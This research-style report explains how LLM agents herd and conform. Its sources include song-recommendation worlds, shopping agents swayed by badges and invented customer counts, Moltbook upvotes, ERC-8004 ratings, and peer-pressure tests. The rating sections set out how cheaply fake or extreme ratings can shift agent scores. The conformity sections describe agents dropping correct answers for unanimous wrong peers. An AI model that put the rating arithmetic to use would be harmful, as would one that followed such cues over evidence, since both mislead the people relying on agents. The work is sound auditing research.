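- The second agent makes the same choice if its test agrees. If its test disagrees, the evidence is balanced and it flips a coin.
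- If the first two agents chose different tools, their choices cancel out and the third agent starts afresh. If they chose the same tool, the third agent follows them even when its own test disagrees, because their two choices together outweigh one test. Every later agent is in the same position, since the third agent's choice adds no information.

The first two agents both choose the working tool with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595. They both choose the broken one with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases, the process restarts. About 25% of cascades therefore settle on the broken tool (0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595)), however many agents follow.

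| Private test right | Cascade settles on the right option | Majority of 25 independent agents right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 85% |
| 70% | 75% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 94% | almost 100% |

No agent in this story makes a mistake in reasoning. The group loses information because a choice doesn't show the test behind it.

This also makes a cascade easy to break. The odds in favour of the popular tool stay at about 3:1 whether three agents have chosen it or 3,000. If someone publishes one more test result against it, the odds fall to 1.3:1, and the next agent whose own test also goes against it will reject it. Adding a few overconfident agents, which act on their own evidence regardless of the crowd, is less reliable. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) discusses models with such agents and notes that wrong cascades remain possible unless the overconfidence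 is extreme.

### A test with parallel worlds

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested whether early endorsements attract later ones among people, using an online experiment called Music Lab. Participants could download 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers divided the participants into separate "worlds", each with its own download counts. Participants saw these counts in eight worlds but not in a separate independent world, where downloads measured how much people liked each song without that influence. Success was more unequal among songs in the worlds with visible counts, and it varied more from one world to another.

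Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with language models. An auditor could follow the same steps with products, tools or forum posts:

1. Choose items that the models cannot already know. The researchers generated 48 new songs and gave the models only the titles and lyrics.
2. Vary the agents. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres, but all agents in a world ran on the same model.
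3. Run an independent world. One after another, 1,440 agents picked four titles from a randomly ordered list, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. They saw no counts.
4. Run eight worlds of 720 agents each that show how many recommendations every song has received so far. Each world starts from zero, and the list order stays random.
5. Run eight more worlds in which the counts also set the order of the list, with the most recommended song at the top.
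6. Compare these worlds with the independent world and with one another, then compare early choices with later ones.

The independent world is twice as large as the others so that it can be split at random into two halves of 720 agents. The difference between the halves shows how much two worlds would differ by chance alone. Across 13 models, the experiment used 168,480 agents.

### What the models did when they saw the counts

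Visible counts changed the outcome for every model. To measure how far a world moved from the independent one, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p log(p ÷ q)

Here p is a song's share of recommendations in the world with counts, q is its share in the independent world, and the sum runs over all songs. D is zero if the shares are identical. If two songs split the recommendations evenly in the independent world but 90 to 10 in the world with counts, D is 0.37 with natural logarithms. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure when they saw the songs in random order with counts, and about four times when the songs were ordered by count.

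The worlds also diverged from one another. With popularity-ordered lists, a song's share differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds of the same model, compared with 0.3 points between halves of the independent world. Song shares averaged only 2.1%, so a song's success depended heavily on its world. All 13 models were less predictable than people when counts appeared in random order. With ordered lists, three of the models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people.

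The table shows how inequality changed. "Reasoning models" are the five models that the researchers ran in a mode that reasons before answering.

| Population | Gini coefficient without counts | Rise when counts are visible | Rise when counts also set the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Reasoning models | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Other models | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

Even agents that saw no counts (first column) concentrated their recommendations far more than people did, because agents running on the same model tend to like the same songs. An auditor who finds a high Gini coefficient on an agent forum therefore can't attribute it to a feedback loop without a baseline in which agents choose independently.

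The researchers also tested whether the songs' later popularity correlated more strongly with their independent appeal or with the choices of the first 30 agents. The table gives the correlations.

| Population | Counts visible: match with independent appeal | Counts visible: match with first 30 | Ordered list: match with independent appeal | Ordered list: match with first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
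| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. With ordered lists, the choices of its first 30 agents predicted the songs' later shares almost perfectly (0.998), while the songs' appeal to independent agents hardly predicted them (0.118).

People's early mistakes tended to fade. Following Arnout van de Rijt's reanalysis of Music Lab, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the independent ranking. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the later half was closer to that ranking. The models showed no such consistent improvement, and with ordered lists their average change was close to zero. This matters less for GPT-5 than for Gemma 3 4B, because GPT-5's recommendations already had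 a correlation of 0.82 with its independent choices, which left less to correct. A correction might also have appeared in runs with more than 720 agents.

### Capability and the size of the menu

More capable models were less susceptible. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and a composite index of benchmark scores was −0.85 with ordered lists and −0.55 with counts in random order, though the second correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. It is unclear whether general capability or reasoning before answering makes the difference, since the reasoning models also scored much higher on average. GPT-5 nano reasons, but with ordered lists it diverged more than some of the models that don't. Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility on such simple tasks to decline as models improve. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so its averages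 may overstate the problem for systems that use those models.

Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes answers more uniform, slightly increased average divergence among the eight models without reasoning, so randomness in the models' answers did not cause the divergence. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four cut average divergence with ordered lists from 1.19 to 0.75. An agent can only recommend what it has read, and with four choices it mostly read what was already popular.

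### What a test with songs leaves open

The experiment is good evidence that visible endorsements can concentrate trust and that the winners can be partly arbitrary. It doesn't show that agents will spread factual errors. There is no correct ranking of songs, so an agent that recommends a popular one hasn't made a mistake. Its task was to recommend songs to others, and earlier recommendations are arguably relevant to that. On a factual question, an agent may know the answer or be able to check it, which gives it a reason to resist a popular error. Finding out whether it does would require tests with known answers.

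The comparison with people is also loose, as the researchers acknowledge. People listened to songs and downloaded them, while models read lyrics and recommended them. When counts did not set the order, people saw a grid and models saw a list. People also strongly tended to choose whatever was at the top of a list, even when the order was random, while most models had almost no such tendency. People were therefore responding partly to position when they saw ordered lists, so the models may be even more sensitive to popularity than the comparison suggests. Settling this would require a matched experiment with people.

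Each population also ran on a single model. Real agent markets mix models, which could weaken the loop, but only if the models differ in what they endorse.

### Concentration before anyone has followed anyone

In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 agents chose daily for 30 days among 20 carriers with different prices, ratings and capacities. On the first day, before any agent could react to another's choice, 14 to 37 of the 50 agents chose the same carrier, depending on the run. When the researchers gave the same set of carriers to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three had the same favourite. Mixing the three vendors' models in one market had no clearly detectable effect on concentration.

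Concentration then fell, with the three most popular carriers receiving 79% of first choices on the first day and 42% of recent first choices by the end of the month. The favourites ran out of trucks and raised their prices, which sent customers elsewhere. One excellent carrier started with a poor rating based on four reviews, won 81 loads and ended with a rating close to its true reliability. Limited capacity was the main cause of this correction. When the researchers slowed the price changes, the favourite declined more slowly but ended at about the same share. A web page or a forum post can serve any number of agents at once, so no comparable limit would push agents towards its rivals.

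Adding a popularity score to each carrier's listing made no clear difference, unlike in the song experiment. Ezaki and colleagues ran that version only five times, so they could have missed a modest effect. The agents could also compare prices and already see how many reviews each carrier had, so they may have learned little from the extra score.

### Popularity cues in shopping

A single agent's response to a popularity cue is easier to measure than a whole market's. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents pages of eight products and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. All three models tested preferred products with more reviews. An "Overall Pick" badge had a much larger effect, raising the chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model.

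The estimates also indicate how strong a feedback loop could become. In the statistical model, a product's chance of selection is proportional to its number of reviews raised to a power β, all else equal. The Pólya urn has β = 1. The estimate is below 1 for all three AI models, so doubling a product's reviews less than doubles its appeal. If every purchase added a review, one product's early lead over an identical product would slowly shrink.

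A badge for the current leader changes this. Suppose the badge multiplies a product's appeal by b and always goes to the product with more reviews. The ratio of the leader's reviews to the other product's, r, then settles where r = b × r^β, which gives r = b^(1/(1−β)).

| Shopping agent | β | Effect of the badge, b | Long-run ratio of reviews between two identical products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 2.9 | 6 to 1 |
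| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 6.7 | 45 to 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 2.2 | 22 to 1 |

These ratios extrapolate far beyond the changes that Allouah and colleagues tested, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. But they suggest that labeling the winner can do more harm than the count itself.

Sellers can also write such labels themselves. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) added one sentence to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o and headphones, "A popular choice" was worth 0.7% of the price and "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" was worth 1.3%. Claiming to be the best-selling model with over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9%, and claiming to be number one with over 100,000 was worth 21.4%. The wording changed along with the numbers, so it is unclear which mattered. The agents had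 no way to check the claims, so a seller could start a loop by inventing customers.

The same claims had very different effects on other models. The 10,000-customer claim was worth a price premium of 13.4% for Llama-3.3-70B but only 1.8% for Claude Sonnet. Such differences partly reflect how sensitive each model is to price, since even a weak cue will offset a large premium when price barely affects a model's choices.

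The price test also distinguishes between cues that win about equally often at equal prices. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the 10,000-customer claim every time, but it also chose a product with a neutral factual sentence almost every time. Counting wins alone would make the two sentences look about equally persuasive, but the price test measured the neutral sentence's effect at just 2%.

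Some simulations have found weaker or less consistent effects. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026) varied the ratings, popularity badges and comments that simulated users saw. The users' comments matched the mood of the comments they read, but their choices showed almost no herding. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) let likes and reshares build up on a simulated microblog with 558 agents. How strongly the agents responded to those counts depended on how many posts they saw at once and which kinds of response the prompt described as typical, so results from one interface are a poor guide to results from another.

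### Predicting a cascade from one agent

Running 17 worlds for every change to an interface would take a lot of computation. Baumann and Starnini (2026) showed in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* that questioning a single agent repeatedly can replace most of that work. They told an agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then asked whether it would share the post too. They repeated each combination of conditions 200 times to estimate the probability that the agent would share. Using these probabilities, a standard model of how behaviour spreads through networks predicted quite accurately how far each post would spread among 1,000 agents, including how many initial sharers it needed to spread widely.

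The prediction worked only if the questions matched what the agents would see in the network. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had, although the proportion was the same. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were wrong, and the error grew when some agents had many more contacts than others.

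A post's content mattered most where agents had few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82% of the time for the gun-rights post and no more than 23% of the time for each of the other three. On a sparse network, the gun-rights post spread from under 2% of the agents to about 73%, while the reach of the other posts grew only gradually with the number of initial sharers.

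All the agents ran on one small model, had no memory and had instructions to maximise engagement. An auditor would need to repeat the questions with the real system's model, prompt and display. If its agents remember earlier rounds, the questions must also include that history.

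## Auditing ratings in live agent networks

Moltbook and the ERC-8004 register publish enough data for outsiders to audit their agents' endorsements of one another. Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, launched in late January 2026. Agents post in topic communities, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that fetches a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and carries it out.

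### Upvotes on Moltbook

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) collected 20,040 posts from the forum's first twelve days. The Gini coefficient was 0.601 for posts per account and 0.992 for upvotes received per account. Differences in how much accounts posted cannot explain the concentration of upvotes, because the two figures would have been close if every post had attracted a similar number of votes. The top 1% of accounts received 97.0% of the upvotes. Without the 16 most upvoted accounts, the Gini coefficient for upvotes falls to 0.837, which is still very high.

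Accounts that started posting earlier received far more upvotes. Price and colleagues sorted accounts into four equal groups by the date of their first post. The earliest group received an average of 1,692 upvotes per account, and the later groups received 33, 16 and 1.9. The median was 21 for the earliest group and 1 for the latest, so a few very popular accounts explain most of the gap in averages, but not all of it.

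This comparison is unfair to latecomers, because an account that joined on the tenth day had only two days to collect votes, and the researchers did not correct for that. Early accounts may also have had more skilled owners or less competition. An auditor can't restart a live forum several times, as researchers did in the song experiment, but could record vote counts every hour and compare the votes that early and late accounts' posts receive in the first day after posting.

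The vote counts also need checking. One post had 886,840 upvotes, although the researchers found only 15,083 accounts that had posted or commented. Their averages imply more than four million upvotes in total. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) covers 1.3 million posts up to 9 March, including the same twelve days, but reports only 3.2 million upvotes in total and no more than 7,858 on any post. Moltbook may have removed votes or posts in the meantime, or the two collections may have captured different posts.

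Upvotes on the forum look less concentrated in the later data. The top 1% of agents held 43.5% of them, less than half the earlier share, but the Gini coefficient was still at least 0.90. An auditor who reported only the Gini coefficient would have missed most of this difference.

### Whether votes followed quality

Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between a Moltbook post's upvotes and its length (0.063) or whether it contained a link (0.018). Upvotes correlated more strongly with the number of comments (0.317), probably because votes and comments both make a post more visible. They conclude that votes on Moltbook don't indicate quality.

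These correlations alone are weak evidence for that conclusion. A long post with links isn't necessarily a good one, and a linear correlation can miss a real relationship when more than half of the posts have no upvotes and a few have thousands. Length did predict whether a post got any reaction. Among posts with up to ten words, 16.6% got one, compared with 84.8% of those with 500 words or more. A better test would have people grade a random sample of posts without seeing the votes, then compare the ranking by grade with the ranking by votes.

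The forum's instructions are a stronger reason to doubt the votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instructions to identify six changes, then compared those changes with what the agents did. Agents largely ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, unless it was an explicit step in the checklist. An agent that read a good post without upvoting it may have done so because voting wasn't on its checklist.

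Agents also almost never downvoted. Downvotes on posts amounted to 0.6% of upvotes, while on Reddit they typically make up 10–20% of votes. A low score on Moltbook could therefore mean either that a post was bad or that nobody read it.

The forum's trust score, called karma, is harder still to interpret. The account with the most karma had about 235,000 points but only four posts. No post had more than 7,858 upvotes, so votes on those four can account for at most about 31,000 points. Zerhoudi and colleagues infer that the karma came from outside the normal voting process. It could instead have come from votes that no longer appear on the posts. Either way, an agent that used karma to decide whom to trust would have ranked this account first, even though the visible votes on its posts can't explain its score.

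### Unequal votes without lasting leaders

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found no agents with lasting influence on Moltbook over the same twelve days. They mapped who commented on whom each day and ranked the accounts with PageRank. After the first few days, the top accounts' share of total PageRank dropped sharply and stayed low. A few accounts still stood out each day, but not the same ones from day to day.

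This is compatible with extreme inequality in upvotes. Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts, and on each of twelve days a different account receives all the votes. Nobody leads for more than a day, yet over the whole period twelve accounts hold all the votes in equal shares, so the Gini coefficient is 1 − 12/10,000 = 0.9988. Price and colleagues added up votes over the whole period, while Li and colleagues describe turnover from one day to the next. The time frame cannot explain the whole difference, however, because Li and colleagues also ranked accounts on comments accumulated since the launch, and the top accounts' share fell in that ranking too.

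The two groups also used different measures, one counting upvotes and the other comments. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) likewise counted only comments and replies. Together, the figures suggest that comments were much less concentrated than upvotes.

| What researchers counted | Source | Period | Share at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
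| Upvotes received | Price and colleagues | To 8 February | Top 1% of accounts: 97% |
| Upvotes received | Zerhoudi and colleagues | To 9 March | Top 1% of accounts: 43.5% |
| Incoming comment links | Hou and Ji | To 2 February | Top 10% of accounts: nearly half |
| Comments received | Li and colleagues | To 8 February | Most commented-on account: about 0.2% |

Votes also had little effect on the agents that received them. Li and colleagues compared each batch of ten posts by an agent with its next ten, and the later posts were no closer in content to the agent's popular posts than to its unpopular ones. This comparison does not show whether votes influenced other voters.

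They also tested agents by publishing 45 posts that asked them to name influential accounts or notable posts. Thirty of the posts got no comments, and only one got valid recommendations. This test is less informative because agents that don't answer a question may still follow the same accounts.

Twelve days is also a short time to look for lasting influence, especially on a forum where, according to Price and colleagues, half the accounts were active for less than two and a half minutes. The evidence shows only that attention was very unequal and that being at the top one day was a poor predictor of being there the next.

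### Who was voting

Moltbook's public data include the number of votes but not the voters' names. Auditors therefore can't tell how many owners or models a post's upvotes came from, or in what order the votes arrived. They also can't calculate a score such as EigenTrust, which requires knowing who endorsed whom.

Very few people could be behind the votes. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) cites an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. At that average, a dozen people could produce a thousand upvotes.

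Some voters may not have been agents. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, journalists reported four days after the launch that the forum's database was open to the public. It exposed the access keys of 1.5 million agents, so anyone could impersonate any of them. Moltbook then secured the database and reset the keys. This doesn't prove that anyone forged votes, but forging them was easiest while the early accounts were gaining their lead.

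A few accounts received most of the votes, regardless of who cast them, but the data can't show that many separate AI agents preferred those accounts. The inequality was also measured between accounts, not owners. Trust is more concentrated than it looks if one person owns several of the top accounts, and it may be less concentrated if one person owns thousands of the accounts without votes.

### Moltbook after the launch

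Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues followed the forum until 6 October and found that weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90%. By October, agents were still writing around 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents joined daily. The studies of the first twelve days therefore describe an unusual launch period rather than how the forum works now.

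Some early findings have held up. Downvotes made up only 0.31% of votes on posts over the eight months. Upvotes also continued to grow more slowly than comments: a post with ten times as many comments had about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit it would have about ten times as many. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations for this difference, including the author's karma and the number of downvotes.

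Comment counts are no more reliable than votes as a measure of endorsement. Spam accounts left about ten million comments, roughly half of all those the researchers stored, on 0.8% of the posts.

### What an ERC-8004 rating contains

The ERC-8004 register identifies the account behind each rating, so auditors can go further than on Moltbook. Xiong and colleagues collected all 155,300 ratings on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) up to 13 May 2026. Each record contains a numerical rating, two tags, the rated agent and the reviewer's account. It may also include proof of payment and a link to evidence of a completed task.

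The register has no official score. Its software returns the plain average of the ratings from the reviewers and tags the user selects. The standard warns that averaging over all reviewers invites fake accounts, and it leaves the filtering to outside services. Xiong and colleagues say the services meant to rate reviewers do not exist yet.

They set four conditions that a score must meet before anyone can rely on it:

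1. **Commensurability:** the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. **Robustness:** a few hostile ratings cannot move the score wherever the attacker likes.
3. **Groundedness:** each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
4. **Economic soundness:** manipulating the score costs more than the attacker can gain from it.

The register currently meets none of these conditions. It fails the first because reviewers use the same field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Selecting a single tag doesn't solve the problem. On Ethereum, ratings tagged "review" have a median of 4, but a quarter are 86 or higher, evidently because some reviewers mark out of 5 and others out of 100. An agent rated 5 out of 5 by one reviewer and 90 out of 100 by another would average 47.5.

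Scores also don't agree across blockchains. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two scores had a correlation of 0.05. Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to correlate, but a buyer who looked up the same agent on both chains could still get very different impressions.

### Why a plain average fails

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and an attacker wants the average to be τ. After one more rating, v, the average will be (n·m + v) ÷ (n + 1). Setting this equal to τ gives the rating that the attacker needs:

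v = (n + 1)τ − n·m

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. An attacker could bring that average down to zero with a single rating of v = 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000, because the register accepts any number from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸. The same formula works for raising a score.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack but not a slightly more patient one. An attacker who wants to raise an average from m to τ then needs k ratings of 100, where

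k = n(τ − m) ÷ (100 − τ), rounded up.

An agent with ten ratings and an average of 85 needs five more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. Most agents have so few ratings that one rating of 100 is enough, as it is for the median agent on each chain. At the median fee, one rating costs $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Even the agent with 1,552 ratings would fall below 90 after 171 ratings of zero, which would cost $0.46 on Base and about $9.40 on Ethereum.

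A median is much harder to move, since an attacker needs about as many ratings as the agent already has. But 1,552 fake ratings cost only about $4 on Base at these prices, so a system that uses a median also needs to limit how many ratings one party can submit.

To judge the fourth condition, Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of an attack with what agents earn. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one rating. An attacker wouldn't necessarily capture that money, and the researchers did not test whether manipulated scores had caused anyone a loss. Still, because ratings cost so little, even a tiny return would make an attack worthwhile.

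### Ratings without evidence of an interaction

Nearly all ratings lack evidence that the reviewer used the agent. On Ethereum, 98.7% of ratings have neither a payment proof nor a link to a task, as do 99.3% on Base and 100.0% on BNB Smart Chain.

Reviewers might have paid without attaching the proof, so Xiong and colleagues also searched the payment records on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever made the type of transfer used by x402, the payment protocol for agents, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The test is generous because it counts payments to anyone, not just to the rated agent.

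The other reviewers did not necessarily invent their ratings. They may have used a free service, or paid in another way or from another account. Some tags, such as "reachable", record whether an agent responds, which a monitoring program can check without buying anything. But a buyer can't tell genuine ratings like these from invented ones, and should give both little weight.

### Reviewers with a common funder

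An owner can get around the register's ban on self-rating by opening another account. Every new account needs a little money for fees, and the blockchain records who sent it. Xiong and colleagues therefore traced each reviewer's first funds and flagged reviewers with a common source as possible Sybil identities. They then removed those reviewers' ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
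| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers who share a first funder | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from these reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Cryptocurrency exchanges could produce the same pattern among honest reviewers. People often buy currency on an exchange and withdraw it to a new account, so thousands of strangers can have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as funders but do not mention excluding exchanges. If a few large exchanges supplied the first funds for 60% of new accounts, the test would flag about 60% of any large group of honest, unconnected reviewers.

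Agent platforms may also cause false alarms. One account associated with a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 agent identities and transferred nearly all of them to separate accounts. If a platform also paid its customers' first fees, those customers would look like one person.

The payment proofs on Base give some reason to take this possibility seriously. The test flagged 713 of the 770 ratings that came with a proof, and the researchers conclude that such proofs mean little because reviewers can enter whatever they like. But 669 of the proofs refer to real payments, so roughly 600 of the flagged ratings must cite one. Nearly all of that money went through one marketplace's shared account, and the researchers did not match the payers to the reviewers. The flagged reviewers may have copied other people's payment details, or they may be real customers whose accounts the marketplace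 funded.

Behaviour can separate these cases better than funding alone. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewer accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them did nothing afterwards. Unconnected customers of an exchange would be unlikely to behave this way. The common-funder test alone would miss these accounts because it excludes smart contracts.

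On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of these were exactly 70. The reviewers may belong to a company that runs automated checks with no intent to deceive, but if one party controls all 20, an auditor should still count them as one opinion. For agents that had other ratings left, removing the flagged ratings lowered scores by a median of 11.0 points on Ethereum but raised them by a median of 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain.

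Before treating the flagged shares as estimates of fraud, an auditor should remove known exchange and platform accounts from the list of funders and run the test again. It also helps to run the test on an equally large random sample of accounts that opened in the same weeks but never rated anyone. If 85% of those accounts also share a funder, then 90.6% among reviewers is little evidence of fraud.

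The test can also miss fraud, since an attacker can fund each account through a different exchange. Using many accounts can distort ownership figures too. BNB Smart Chain appears to have the most evenly spread ownership of agents, with a Gini coefficient of 0.133, compared with 0.733 on Ethereum. But roughly half of its registered agents share one template description, so a few operators may be using a new account for each agent.

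### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard:

- **Working agents:** define one test that distinguishes a working agent from a reserved name. Only 3% to 15% of registered agents, depending on the chain, have a valid description file that lists a service.
- **Scales:** give every tag a unit, a permitted range and a direction, and reject ratings outside the range.
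- **Averaging:** use a median or an average that drops extreme values, and limit each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- **Evidence:** require each rating to refer to a completed payment or a confirmed task, or at least show how many ratings do.
- **Cost:** make influence expensive, for example with a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their rating.
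- **Common control:** limit the influence of each funder or verified identity instead of each account, and extend the ban on self-rating to accounts with the same funder as the owner.

The researchers sent their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper in response to their comments. Some developers have already made partial repairs. The Nuwa version of the register limits ratings to between 0 and 100, and a service called Helixa ignores the plain average and calculates its own score. These repairs help only the people who use them.

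Nobody has yet tested the six changes together. They differ in how much they depend on knowing who the reviewers are. Fixed scales and a median don't depend on this, so the standard's designers could adopt them first. Requiring a payment offers limited protection, because an owner can pay their own agent from a second account and lose only the fees. Deposits would deter cheats, but also honest customers who want to review a one-cent purchase. Like the common-funder test, a limit per funder would count all customers of one exchange as a single reviewer, and an attacker who used ten exchanges as ten.

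## Testing whether discussion corrects errors or entrenches them

In an experiment, researchers can record an agent's answer before it sees other agents' endorsements, then check whether discussion improves it. Upvotes and ratings don't show that first answer.

### Comparing answers before and after

The basic test has four steps:

1. Ask each agent a question with a known answer, and record its reply before it sees any other.
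2. Show it its peers' answers and ask again.
3. Count how many right answers became wrong, as a share of the answers that were right at first, and how many wrong answers became right, as a share of those that were wrong.
4. Repeat the test with peers that take no position, because some models often change their answers when someone asks twice.

The two rates alone don't show whether discussion helped, because they apply to different numbers of answers. If a model alone is right with probability a, corrects a share B of its wrong answers and loses a share H of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

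(1 − a) × B − a × H

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and discussion leads it to correct 30% of its wrong answers but change 15% of its right answers to wrong ones. It gains 6 percentage points and loses 12, so its accuracy falls to 74%, even though a wrong answer is twice as likely to be corrected as a right answer is to be lost.

### Unanimous peers

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) ran this test on four small open-weight models with 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model saw the answers of six simulated peers, without reasons. The peers either all chose the right option, all chose the same wrong option, or split, with three right and the other three each choosing a different wrong option.

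| Model | Right answers lost, mixed peers | Right answers lost, all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

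Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with mixed peers, unanimously wrong peers caused a 47-percentage-point increase in the share of right answers that models lost, while unanimously right peers caused only a 19-point increase in the share of errors that models corrected.

Their baseline exaggerates the difference because mixed peers already favoured the right answer, which had three votes while no wrong answer had more than one. Comparing the two unanimous conditions directly gives a smaller gap, 62.9% against 51.5%. The researchers acknowledge that some of that gap may reflect difficulty, because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder for it. Qwen shows no such gap, having followed unanimous peers more than 95% of the time whether they were right or wrong.

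Wrong peers also made the models' errors more alike. When all six peers agreed on a wrong option, the models switched 56.8% of their already wrong answers to that option. With mixed peers, they switched only 20.7% to a different wrong option. These switches don't change how many answers are right, but they can concentrate scattered errors on one wrong option, so that it gets more votes than the right answer.

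### Majority size, dissent and authority labels

When all six peers said they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers. Qwen changed 7.4%, but Mistral and Llama changed about 44%, so an auditor who skipped the fourth step could mistake ordinary instability for conformity. The overall rate rose to 31.2% when two peers took a position and to 34.9% when all six did. The peers who took a position were always split evenly between right and wrong answers, so the increase shows the effect of more peers taking sides, not of a larger majority.

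The experiment with authority labels has a similar problem. Qu and colleagues gave between one and five of the six peers a title such as "research director", and the untitled peers backed the opposite answer. Going from one titled peer to five made the models about 30 points more likely to switch to the titled peers' answer when it was right, and 28 points more likely when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to the titles, but the number of peers backing that answer also rose from one to five, so majority size could explain much of the effect.

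Adding one title without changing anyone's answer is a cleaner test. With mixed peers, the title raised the share of right answers lost from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered the share of errors corrected from 32.7% to 30.4%. With unanimous peers, the difference was two to three points. The title therefore had some influence, but much less than unanimity did.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40 agents, in which 80% had instructions to oppose a policy privately. Between 55% and 65% conformed at each group size, with no clear trend. The agents also had instructions to fit in, so the experiment shows that agents can voice agreement without holding the belief, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

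Models kept far more of their right answers when their peers were mixed than when all of them were wrong, but the mixed groups included three correct allies, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of just one. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment with people, one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues cite this result as evidence that unanimity drives conformity more than the size of the majority does.

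Stronger models conform too. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked each model the same question many times before and after showing it an invented consensus. Comparing the two sets of answers separates the peers' influence from random variation between samples.

### When the peers are real

Real peers can give reasons and change their own minds. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a debate among three copies of a small Qwen model acting as judges. When they disagreed at first, incorrect peers swayed the correct judge in 35–40% of cases. Yet the debate lowered accuracy only from 87.8% to 87.0%, because the judges disagreed in only a minority of cases and some changes corrected errors. A version with two weaker models was less accurate, at 84.5%.

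A changed answer is often no better than the original. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared the labels from a panel of debating agents with a single reference model's labels on three datasets. Where the labels differed, the panel was right 54.3%, 50.2% and 29.6% of the time. The pattern changed with the choice of reference model, so debate may not have caused all of these differences.

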